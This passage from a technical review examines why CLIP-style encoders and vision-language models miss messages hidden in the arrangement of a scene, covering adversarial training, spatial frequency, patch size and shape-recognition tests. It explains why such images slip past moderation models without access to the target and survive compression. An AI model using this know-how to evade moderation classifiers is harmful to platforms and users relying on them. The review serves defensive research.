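CLIP also makes invariance errors on ordinary, unaltered photographs, so hidden messages are one case of a wider weakness. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP ViT-L/14 embeds almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, embeds far apart (below 0.6). *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a benchmark based on such pairs, which covers nine kinds of difference, including orientation, number and viewpoint.

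### How large the two changes are

A worked example gives a sense of scale. If a perturbation uses its full allowance of 8/255 on all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image, the Euclidean distance from the original is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2.$$

Now compare two renderings of a street, one with a hidden letter and one without. Suppose that the letter covers 20% of the picture, that dark coats there replace pavement 80 levels brighter, and that the rest is identical. The distance is then

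$$\frac{80}{255}\sqrt{0.2\times 150{,}528}\approx 54.4.$$

The letter changes individual pixels ten times as much as the perturbation does, and the whole picture about four and a half times as much. These figures are assumed, not measured. In a real pair, the difference between the images would often be larger, because rearranging people to form a letter also changes the scene around them.

If the coats were only 18 levels darker than the pavement, the letter's Euclidean distance would be about 12, the same as the perturbation's. The two changes would still differ in arrangement, because the letter darkens one large connected region, while a perturbation can brighten one pixel and darken the next.

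Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to meaning. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Similarity scores have the same weakness. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses pairs of pictures with a difference in detail that changes the correct answer to a question. People can reliably spot the difference, but the CLIP embeddings of the paired pictures have an average similarity of 0.95.

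### Training against one error can worsen the other

The standard defence against perturbations is adversarial training, in which developers add perturbed images to the training data with their original labels. The model learns to keep its output constant within some distance ε of each image.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why this can backfire. Every picture has a smallest change, ε*, that alters what people see in it. Training with an ε smaller than ε* produces a model that can still be fooled by larger changes that people consider meaningless, while training with a larger ε pushes the model to give the same answer to two pictures that people read differently.

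A better distance measure would solve this if it always placed pictures with the same meaning closer together than pictures with different meanings. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as the recognition task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

They tested the argument on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They altered digits so that people would read a different number, without changing any pixel by more than 40% of the brightness range, and asked 40 people to label the results. When people did read a different number, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence that reaches 60% accuracy against ordinary perturbations of that size, agreed only 8% of the time.

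Another defence came with a proof that it would keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of that size. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof was valid, but it assumed that such changes never alter the correct label, and most of these did.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train a small network against both errors. The table gives its percentage accuracy on unaltered digits, perturbed digits, and digits altered to change how people read them.

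| Training | Unaltered | Perturbed | Reading changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Against perturbations | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Against perturbations, then against invariance | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Against both at once | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training against both at once gave the best compromise, so the trade-off is less severe than it appears from the second row. But the network still did worse on the last test than it had with no defence.

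These results don't prove that adversarial training would make CLIP worse at reading hidden words. A change of 40% of the brightness range is about 13 times as large as 8/255, and developers of models for photographs often train against changes of only 4/255. Training against such small changes doesn't directly teach a model to ignore a letter that is 80 levels darker than its surroundings. Some invariance may spread beyond the trained range, as it did on MNIST, where networks trained against changes of 20% became more prone to invariance errors at 30% and above. Nobody has shown that it spreads far enough to make a model ignore a hidden letter in a photograph.

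Evidence from photographs is mixed on whether adversarial training makes networks more invariant. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found images that look like one class to people but that a network confidently assigns to another. They blended pairs of these images with an original photograph from the assigned class and measured the network's average confidence in that class across the blends. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, making it more invariant. But the average fell from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a vision transformer and so closer in design to CLIP's encoder.

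The same paper uses a linear map to show when the trade-off is unavoidable. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest factors by which the map stretches a change to its input. Resisting perturbations requires a small $\sigma_{\max}$, and noticing every meaningful change requires a $\sigma_{\min}$ that is not too small. If the ratio $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is fixed and large, lowering $\sigma_{\max}$ also lowers $\sigma_{\min}$. A model can get better at both only if training reduces the ratio.

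Some evidence also suggests that robust encoders preserve meaning well. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reconstructed pictures from the features of an adversarially trained CLIP model. The reconstructions were sometimes mirror images, but they kept the original content. This weakens the general claim that robustness makes encoders lose meaning. It doesn't show whether robust encoders preserve hidden patterns, since a reconstruction could show the right street but lose the word hidden in it.

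### Visibility, access and survival

People notice adversarial perturbations slightly more than the usual definition suggests. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people's choices matched the networks' classifications more often than chance, but only by about 3 to 7 percentage points. The effect grew as the changes increased from 2 to 16 brightness levels.

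Researchers disagree about how far this overlap between people and machines goes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict how a machine would label images designed to fool it, including some that looked like television static. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell to near chance with better controls on the choice of images and answers. Even if people can often predict the machine's label, a perturbation doesn't make them doubt what the photograph shows. A hidden message, by contrast, works only if people can read it, and Qu and colleagues' annotators could read about two thirds of the hidden messages without blurring or shrinking the image.

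Hidden-pattern images, unlike most adversarial perturbations, can also be made without access to the target model. Someone making a perturbation usually optimises it against a particular model, either with full knowledge of its internals or by observing its outputs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) calls these the white-box and black-box settings. Qu and colleagues gave the same hidden-pattern images to all fifteen models they tested, without adapting any image to a particular model, and each model flagged less than a quarter of them.

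That result is also relevant to transfer, which is whether an image made to fool one model also fools others. Perturbations often transfer, but not reliably. In examples from *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a basic perturbation made on a ResNet-50 failed to mislead the newer VLM Qwen3-VL, while a stronger one succeeded. Hidden-pattern images aren't made to fool any one model, so they work on any model that shares the weakness they exploit. Keeping a moderation model secret therefore gives some protection against perturbations but hardly any against hidden-pattern images.

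Resizing and compression tend to weaken perturbations. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, cite earlier work showing that most of a perturbation's strength lies in fine detail, which shrinking and JPEG compression remove first. A perturbation's effect also depends on its alignment with the image. When Veerabadran and colleagues turned a perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, it lost most of its effect on the networks, even though the changes were the same size. Attackers can make perturbations more durable, so processing an image does not guarantee that it is safe.

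A hidden word should survive the same treatment. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and largely preserves each block's average brightness. In an image 224 pixels wide, each letter of OBEY is about seven blocks wide. Shrinking the image tends to make the word easier to read, so the main threat to it is cropping.

### Whether the defences carry over

Adversarial training works well against the error it targets. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested perturbations of at most 4/255 meant to make LLaVA give a caption of the attacker's choice, such as false claims about vaccines. These attacks always succeeded with the original CLIP encoder and never with the adversarially trained versions. But this training teaches encoders to keep their output stable when pixels change slightly, not to respond to changes in the arrangement of the scene, which they must do to detect a hidden word.

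Tests of global structure show little or no benefit from adversarial training. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues found that it made networks rely more on shape than on texture but didn't improve their recognition of objects from the arrangement of parts. In *Semantic Apertures* by Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognised 12.4% of isolated shapes, compared with 32.2% for a standard ResNet-50, although the adversarially trained model was also weaker on ordinary photographs.

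In a related study, Subramanian and colleagues added noise at different levels of detail to find out which levels people and networks use to recognise objects. People relied on a narrow band of levels, while the networks' band was two to four times as wide. Adversarial training made the networks more robust but widened their band further, moving them further from human vision.

These tests used image classifiers, most of them convolutional, so they don't rule out a benefit for CLIP-style encoders. But they mean a platform shouldn't treat an encoder's resistance to perturbations as evidence that the encoder can read hidden messages, and needs to test for each separately.

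### Borderline cases

Some images resemble both kinds, and comparing $M$ with $H$ helps to sort them. The simplest case is plain text written across a photograph, which people see immediately and capable models can read. If a model reads a slur and lets it through, the fault is in its policy or its judgement. A model makes a different error when it labels a mug as a piano because of a paper tag with the word "piano" on it. People see both the mug and the tag and still call the object a mug, so the model is excessively sensitive to the text. The tag isn't an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense, since it is neither small nor hard to notice.

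Camouflaged objects are closer to hidden messages. A moth on bark is hard to find because its colours and markings match the background. If people find it and a model doesn't, the model has made an invariance error. But the moth is a real object in one part of the scene, and a patch of its wing may be enough to identify it. In a hidden-pattern image, the coats and pavement are easy to recognise, but the letter they form together is hard to see. A picture that hides an animal by arranging rocks and trees into its outline is a hidden-pattern image, even if people call it camouflage.

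An image classifier that misses hidden data that people can't see makes neither kind of error, because only a matching decoder can read the data. Digital watermarking and steganography store such data in small changes to an image. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021) measures the changes by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher value means a smaller change, and gives 30 decibels as the level above which people generally can't see the difference. The full-strength perturbation in the worked example comes to about 30 decibels, and the hidden letter to about 17, so a watermark can be as faint as an adversarial perturbation. But a watermark doesn't change how people read the image or, normally, a moderation model's verdict.

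The low-visibility images of Qu and colleagues are harder to classify because $H$ depends on how people view the image. A model that allows such an image matches the judgment of people who see it at full size, but makes an invariance error by the standard of people who see a blurred or shrunken copy. The second standard should count for moderation, since users often see pictures as thumbnails and can learn from a caption where to look.

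Classical illusions differ again because they fool people. Two equal lines look unequal, or two identical greys look different. Here $H$ could mean what people see or what a measurement would show, and a model can't match both. A hidden word creates no such conflict, because people who read it are right about what the picture contains. As Chen and Soydaner note, classical illusions also fool neural networks, though not always in the way they fool people, and VLMs may answer from memory of famous examples. A model's score on classical illusions is therefore poor evidence of whether it can read hidden messages.

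## Fine detail and scale as causes

Squinting at a hidden-pattern image or shrinking it removes fine detail and makes the hidden message easier for people to read. This suggests that models may miss the message because fine detail in the surface scene obscures it, or because the message is too large for a vision encoder that starts from small patches. Both explanations depend on spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness varies across an image.

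### Spatial frequency

A greyscale image can be written as a sum of striped patterns, each a smooth wave of light and dark with its own width, direction and strength. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. A sky that fades gradually towards the horizon consists mostly of waves with one or two cycles per image, while the bricks of a distant wall may require waves with a hundred cycles.

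The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave a picture contains. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at row *x* and column *y* of an image with height *H* and width *W*, then

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{H-1}\sum_{y=0}^{W-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{H}+\frac{vy}{W}\right)}$$

where *u* and *v* are the numbers of cycles down and across the image. $F(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the light and dark stripes. The energy at frequency *r* is the sum of the squared magnitudes of all waves with about that frequency, whatever their direction:

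$$E(r)=\sum_{r\,\le\,\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\,<\,r+1}|F(u,v)|^2$$

A low-pass filter keeps the waves below a chosen frequency and removes the rest, which blurs the picture. The number of pixels also limits the highest frequency a picture can carry, because a wave needs at least two pixels per cycle. A picture 1,000 pixels wide can carry up to 500 cycles across its width, while the 224-pixel input of a standard CLIP model can carry only 112.

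Energy shows how much coarse or fine variation a picture contains, but not where it is, because it is calculated without the phase. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the magnitudes from a picture of one object with the phases from a picture of another, then asked people and VLMs what the result showed. When people named one of the two objects, they named the one that supplied the phases 97.4% of the time. By the same measure, every model did so at least 98.7% of the time. Two pictures could have the same energy at every frequency and still hide different words.

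### Characters at three sizes

If scale matters, a model's success should depend on the size of the hidden message. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IlluChar, a dataset that allows this comparison. It hides digits, English letters and Chinese characters in pictures 1,000 pixels on a side. Large characters measure at least 600 pixels along the longer side, medium ones 200 to 500, and small ones at most 150. Some backgrounds are realistic scenes, such as a winter valley or a futuristic city. The others are noise textures, such as stripes or dots, that change slightly inside the character.

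Six VLMs and ten people tried to read the characters. The table gives the percentage that each read correctly.

| Reader | Noise, large | Noise, medium | Noise, small | Scenes, large | Scenes, medium | Scenes, small | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.6 | 11.4 | 48.7 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.9 | 16.4 | 55.4 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 1.3 | 26.3 | 75.7 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
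| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 17.1 | 74.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| People | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

On the realistic scenes, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 5.2% of the characters and GPT-5.2 read 3.3%, while people read 99%. All six models read at least 87% of the characters when they were shown in black on white.

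In noise, larger characters were generally harder to read. Gemini's score fell from 74.4% on small characters to 1.7% on large ones, and GLM and both Qwen models followed the same pattern. GPT-5.2 did about equally badly on medium and large characters. Claude read almost nothing at any size.

The groups also differ in content, however. The large group consists of 232 single characters, 170 of them Chinese, while the other groups contain strings, such as a short word or a row of digits. GPT-5.2 read only 77.2% of the large characters in black on white, compared with 99.3% of the medium strings, so the large group was harder for it even when nothing was hidden. Gemini had a much smaller gap without a background, reading 91.4% of the large group and 97.1% of the small one, so content alone is unlikely to explain its fall from 74.4% to 1.7%. Content may still contribute, because noise probably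 degrades a Chinese character with many strokes more than it does a simple letter.

The effect of size is weaker in the realistic scenes. Gemini scored about the same there on large and medium characters and higher on small ones, but only 75 scenes contain small characters, so its 12.0% score on them comes from nine scenes.

The ten human participants had unlimited time, and all of them squinted or moved back from the screen without being told to. When Tu and colleagues showed each picture for only one second, accuracy fell to 60%. The 99% figure therefore measures how well people do when they can change their view of the picture. The models received a single fixed view, so 60% is the fairer comparison, and it is still far above the models' scores on the scenes.

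### High-frequency attention bias

Tu and colleagues attribute the failure to "high-frequency attention bias", in which fine detail in the background draws the model's attention away from the coarser shapes of the characters.

They first compared the energy of the hidden-character pictures with that of the same characters on a white background in three frequency bands: up to 100 cycles per image, 300 to 400, and 500 or more. Both kinds of background added a large amount of energy to the two higher bands.

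Next they examined attention in a CLIP vision transformer, as a stand-in for the encoders of VLMs. They took the fifth of each picture that the encoder attended to most strongly and measured how much of that area lay on the characters. The share was nearly 100% for characters on a white background but below 60% for hidden characters.

Gradually removing high frequencies from the hidden-character pictures, while leaving the low frequencies unchanged, raised the share on the characters from 59.6% to 73.7%. Tests on Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same trend, and both also read more characters as the filter became stronger.

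The filtering experiment is the best evidence of the three because it measures the effect of changing the detail. The energy comparison is less informative than it looks. If the CLIP model took the standard 224-pixel input, waves above 112 cycles per image could not have reached it, so the added energy at 300 cycles and beyond could not have distracted it. Nearly everything such an encoder receives is in the band that Tu and colleagues treat as low-frequency. Detail within that band may well distract the encoder, but the comparison doesn't measure that effect. VLMs that accept larger images can receive some of the finer detail.

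The attention scores also leave much of the failure unexplained. A 600-pixel square covers 36% of a 1,000-pixel square picture, so even randomly placed attention would often land on a large character. For large characters, 59.6% of the strongest attention was still in the right place, yet the VLMs read almost none of them. The shift in attention could also be a result of the failure rather than its cause, since an encoder might attend less to a character because it has failed to recognise it.

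### How far models rely on fine detail

If fine detail keeps models from recognising hidden characters, they should also favour it over coarse structure in other tasks. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one object's picture with the high frequencies of another's. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the low-frequency one 79.5% of the time. None of the models exceeded 61.0%. Gemma 4 models named the high-frequency object more often, while InternVL3.5 and most Qwen3.5 models named the low-frequency one slightly more often. Current models therefore rely less on coarse structure than people do, but they don't all favour fine detail.

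These percentages depend heavily on where the researchers set the boundary between low and high frequencies. They chose 15% of the maximum frequency, or about 34 cycles in their 448-pixel pictures. When they lowered the boundary to 5%, or about 11 cycles, the four models they tested chose the high-frequency object at least 98.7% of the time. At 30%, the models nearly always chose the low-frequency object. The participants used mobile devices, whose small screens make coarse structure easier to see, so viewing conditions may explain part of the gap between people and models.

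The noise experiment by Subramanian and colleagues points to a different distinction between people and networks. It used critical-band masking, a method from hearing research, to test 14 people and 76 image classifiers. The researchers reduced photographs to a fifth of their original contrast and added noise in one frequency band at a time. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each band, they measured how much noise it took to cut accuracy to 50%. If a little noise is enough, the person or classifier must be relying on that band.

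People relied on a frequency band one octave wide. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 octaves (about a fivefold range of frequencies) for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. These bands extended both above and below the human one, so coarse noise that hardly affected people made the networks fail. The networks therefore do use low frequencies, but together with a lot of other information. Networks with narrower bands also tended to rely more on shape and less on texture, although this correlation doesn't show that a narrower band causes the difference.

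*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that fine detail can override shape in CLIP-style encoders. The researchers tested OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large open version of CLIP, on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The model chose the shape in 60% of the cases where it named either object. When the researchers blurred the pictures, it chose the shape in 96%, the same rate as people. They did not change the encoder, so it must already have been able to use the shapes. However, blurring reduced its accuracy on a wider set of distorted pictures from 78% to 72%.

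The result may not fully apply to hidden messages, because an object's silhouette is easier to recognise than a word formed by coats and pavement. It still makes distraction by fine detail a plausible part of the explanation.

*Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) tested another possible cause, that CLIP discards coarse variation on the way to the embedding, using linear probes that predicted how much of a photograph's energy lay in each of 12 frequency bands. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the average correlation between the predicted and true values fell from 0.71 halfway through the encoder to 0.52 at the end. The loss was roughly even across the bands, so CLIP did not discard coarse variation in particular. The final projection to the embedding made almost no further difference. But these probes predict energy, which contains no phase, so an embedding could record that a picture has strong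 coarse variation without recording which letters that variation forms.

Reliance on fine detail also has benefits. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) smoothed out rapid changes between neighbouring visual vectors inside the language model, which harmed the reading of text and charts more than other visual tasks. Ordinary printed text is small and sharp, so training a model to read documents probably strengthens its preference for fine detail, which makes it harder for the model to read a word that fills the whole picture.

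### Patch size and character size

Patch size may be another reason why large characters are hard for vision encoders. The following arithmetic uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as an example and does not come from Tu and colleagues.

A 16 by 16 grid of patches takes 16 samples across the image. Each cycle needs two samples, so differences between patches can represent up to 8 cycles per image. A wave with 16 cycles per image completes one cycle inside each patch, and finer texture, up to the limit of 112 cycles, completes several, so the vector for a single patch can record texture. A much slower wave leaves each patch almost uniform and appears mainly as a difference in brightness between patches.

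A capital E with three horizontal bars and two gaps, all equally thick, has two and a half cycles of dark and light from top to bottom. The table shows what happens to those bars at different sizes.

| Height of the E | Comparable to | Frequency of its bars | Thickness of each bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the image | the smallest "large" character in IlluChar | 4.2 cycles per image | 1.9 patches |
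| 25% of the image | one letter of OBEY, if it is as tall as it is wide | 10 cycles per image | 0.8 patches |
| 15% of the image | the largest "small" character in IlluChar | 16.7 cycles per image | 0.5 patches |

A single patch can contain a whole bar of the smallest E and part of a gap. With the largest E, many patches lie entirely inside a bar or a gap, and nothing in them indicates a letter. In a hidden-pattern image, such patches still contain the folds of a coat or the grain of pavement, which the encoder can recognise immediately.

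Tu and colleagues' results fit these estimates. They searched for the combination of filtering and shrinking settings that let a model read the most characters. The best filter kept only waves up to 6 cycles per image for the largest characters and up to 25 for the smallest.

The arithmetic shows that recognising a large letter takes an additional step, in which the encoder combines the brightness and position of many patches. It does not prove that the encoder loses the letter. Sixteen patches are enough to represent 4.2 cycles, and self-attention can compare patches anywhere in the picture, but whether the encoder learns to combine them depends on training.

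Newer models divide pictures more finely, so each token covers a smaller part of a character, which may make the problem worse. Tu and colleagues' figures show that each extra 1,000-pixel picture added 963 tokens to the input of Qwen3-VL 8B. That is a grid of about 31 by 31, in which a large character is at least 18 tokens long.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested the effect of token size directly. They used Gemma 4 E4B, a small VLM that lets users limit the number of visual tokens per picture, so they could vary the grid without retraining the model. They showed it the same hybrid images at each setting.

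| Maximum visual tokens | Low-frequency object chosen |
|---|---|
| 1,120 | 42.1% |
| 560 | 47.6% |
| 280 | 60.5% |
| 140 | 70.8% |
| 70 | 80.5% |

With 1,120 tokens, each one covered about 14 by 14 pixels of the original picture, and the model favoured the high-frequency object. With 70 tokens, each covered more than 50 by 50 pixels, and the model favoured the low-frequency object about as strongly as people did. Similarly, Wolff and colleagues found that blurring affected OpenCLIP models with 14-pixel patches more than those with 32-pixel patches. They suggest that small patches bias a model towards fine texture.

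The Gemma result is good evidence that token size can change what a model relies on, at least in that model. It doesn't show that fewer tokens would reveal hidden words, because the task was to name objects. The software also resizes the picture to fit the token limit, so the effects of larger tokens and lost fine detail are hard to separate.

Results on IlluChar help separate the effects of fine detail and scale. Tu and colleagues' remedy, SMSP, gives the model extra copies of the picture, filtered to remove fine detail and shrunk. With filtering alone, Qwen3-VL 8B read 42.8% of the large characters, up from about 1%. With shrinking as well, it read 77.2%. Shrinking made almost no difference for small characters, raising the share read from 91.2% to 92.0%. Removing fine detail therefore helped at every size, but the model still missed more than half of the large characters without shrinking,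 so scale appears to be a separate obstacle.

### Low contrast as a rival explanation

Filtering removes distracting detail, but it also makes the letters stand out. In the OBEY picture, blurring averages out faces, folds and reflections, so the coats become an even dark area against an even pale one, and the edges of the letters are the strongest contrast left. A model might read a filtered picture more easily because of this contrast rather than because there is less distracting detail.

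If distraction is the problem, the model should recognise a faint shape on a plain background, since nothing competes with it. If low contrast is the problem, the model should still fail. Vadaei and colleagues found that recognition of object shapes fell to between 0% and 24.8% under heavy fog on plain grey, with no competing photograph. Fog changes a picture's appearance as well as its contrast, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of contrast, but it shows that models can fail without a distracting scene.

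Models may also need more contrast than people do to detect coarse patterns. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares the faintest patterns that people and models can detect at different spatial frequencies. The models' results varied a lot, but when they were less sensitive than people, it was mainly at low frequencies. A large, faint letter would fall in this range. On FreqBlind, Qwen2.5-VL read more strings as the pattern grew stronger, but it still missed most at the strongest level, so low contrast is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

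Fine detail doesn't fully explain the failure either. Both kinds of background in IlluChar add high-frequency energy, yet Gemini read 74.4% of the small strings in noise and only 12.0% of those in scenes. The scenes were few and may have had lower contrast. But the gap also fits the CamHarmTI results, where most models could read words made of separate objects but not words formed by a believable scene. A believable scene isn't necessary for failure, though, because Gemini missed more than 98% of large characters in noise alone.

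## Can CLIP-style encoders recognise the arrangement of parts?

Fine detail, size and low contrast can all make a hidden message harder to recognise, but an encoder might also fail because it registers which parts a picture contains and ignores their arrangement. Such an encoder would miss OBEY at any size or contrast, because the word exists only in the arrangement of the coats. Recognising an object by how its parts are arranged, and not by which parts are present, is called configural shape recognition. Studies of older networks found little sign of this ability, but some CLIP-style encoders do well on a test designed to measure it.

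### Texture, local shape and configuration

Discussions of this weakness often merge three different claims. A network with a texture bias classifies by surface pattern when it conflicts with shape, so it labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant. A network that relies on local shape depends on contours within small regions, such as the outline of an ear or a paw. A network that fails to use configuration, the arrangement of parts, gives the same answer whether a cat's ears are on top of its head or under its chin.

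A network can have one of these traits without the others. One that recognises cats by the outline of their ears has no texture bias, but it may still ignore where the ears are. The traits also have different consequences for hidden messages. An encoder that merely prefers texture could still register letters hidden in a street scene, while one that cannot use configuration could not.

### Early evidence from convolutional networks

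Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled silhouettes of objects with the surface texture of other objects, for example giving a teapot the dimples of a golf ball. Shape had some influence on how a convolutional network classified man-made objects, but little or none on how it classified animals. Networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, although they recognised some plain silhouettes.

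The networks' success with silhouettes suggested that they were using short pieces of contour. To test this, Baker and colleagues took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and scrambled the arrangement of their parts. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that this destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. The researchers concluded that the networks use local contour features and have no access to global shape.

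In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the idea of texture bias with the cue-conflict test. Each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the researchers record whether a person's or network's answer matches the shape or the texture. People's answers match the shape about 95% of the time, according to Doshi and colleagues, while ResNet-50's answer matches the texture in 70% to 80% of trials.

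Both groups studied convolutional networks trained to assign object labels. Their findings do not automatically apply to a vision transformer trained on captions.

### What the cue-conflict test measures

The usual score in a cue-conflict test is the share of shape answers among the answers that name either object. If *S* is the number of shape answers and *T* the number of texture answers, then

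$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{S}{S+T}.$$

Suppose a network outputs the shape label for 20 of 100 pictures, the texture label for 60 and another label for 20. Its shape bias is 25%. Further training makes it worse at recognising textures, and it now outputs the shape label for 20 pictures, the texture label for 5 and another label for 75. Its shape bias rises to 80%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

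Doshi and colleagues correct the shape bias by multiplying it by the share of all trials with a shape answer and taking the square root of the product. In this example, the corrected score still rises, from 0.22 to 0.40.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also criticise the pictures and the procedure. The supposed textures include colour and pieces of contour, so a "texture" answer may depend on local shape. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

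An experiment by Doshi and colleagues supports the point about backgrounds. When they removed the texture from the background, left the object unchanged and repeated the test on the same 86 networks, shape-bias scores rose substantially.

The test's results for CLIP-style encoders are also confusing. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that OpenCLIP models show no clear shape preference on the test, and attributes this to the test itself because other research links caption training with greater reliance on shape. The blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues supports this explanation, since blurring alone made their OpenCLIP model choose the shape as often as people do.

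*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a more favourable result: encoders trained with guidance from language gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than standard ones. The same doubt applies here, because the encoders may have become better at recognising shapes, worse at recognising textures, or both.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues used a simpler procedure than putting cues in conflict. They removed one kind of information from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy people and networks kept. To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges. To suppress global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. They used a 6 by 6 grid to suppress local shape.

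Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows what percentage of their accuracy on the original photographs the people and five of the networks kept.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
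| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| ViT, trained on labels | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, which is hard to reconcile with an inherent texture bias. It lost far more accuracy when the tiles were small. In a 224-pixel image, the tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one, so this network depended on contours that fit in the larger tiles but not the smaller ones.

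A ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, which have distinctive surface patterns.

Better training greatly reduced ResNet-50's dependence on local shape without changing its architecture, raising its score on the small tiles from 28% to 62%. But it did not help every design, and EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 stayed below 25%. The training data also matter, since networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs.

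These comparisons have some weaknesses. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they were unusually easy. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, and some of the newer networks may have been trained on images with similar distortions.

CLIP keeps 76% of its accuracy when an image's 36 tiles are shuffled, so it can often do without their arrangement, though an encoder that ignored arrangement completely would lose no accuracy. People scored the same as CLIP, and they can certainly use arrangement when they need it, so this score doesn't show whether CLIP-style encoders can too. Testing this requires pictures in which the arrangement is the only clue.

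### One set of tiles, two animals

Doshi and colleagues built such pictures by adapting visual anagrams, in which the same pieces form two different images. Each picture is a 4 by 4 grid of square tiles. For example, one set of tiles forms a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, all in the same black paint texture on a grey background.

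Ordinary shuffling can produce pictures unlike anything in the encoder's training data, but both arrangements of an anagram show a recognisable animal. The two pictures contain the same tiles, so a network that ignores their arrangement must give the same answer to both and can be right about only one.

The researchers therefore give credit only when a network recognises both animals. If $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair *i*, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the correct labels and *f* is the network, the Configural Shape Score over *N* pairs is

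$$\text{CSS}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right].$$

The bracket is 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. With nine possible answers for each picture, random guessing gets both right in 1 of 81 pairs, or about 1.2%.

This number avoids the main flaw of the cue-conflict score because a network cannot raise it by doing worse on textures. The table shows results for some of the 86 networks, and the last column gives each percentage as a number of pairs.

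| Network | Training | Score (%) | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
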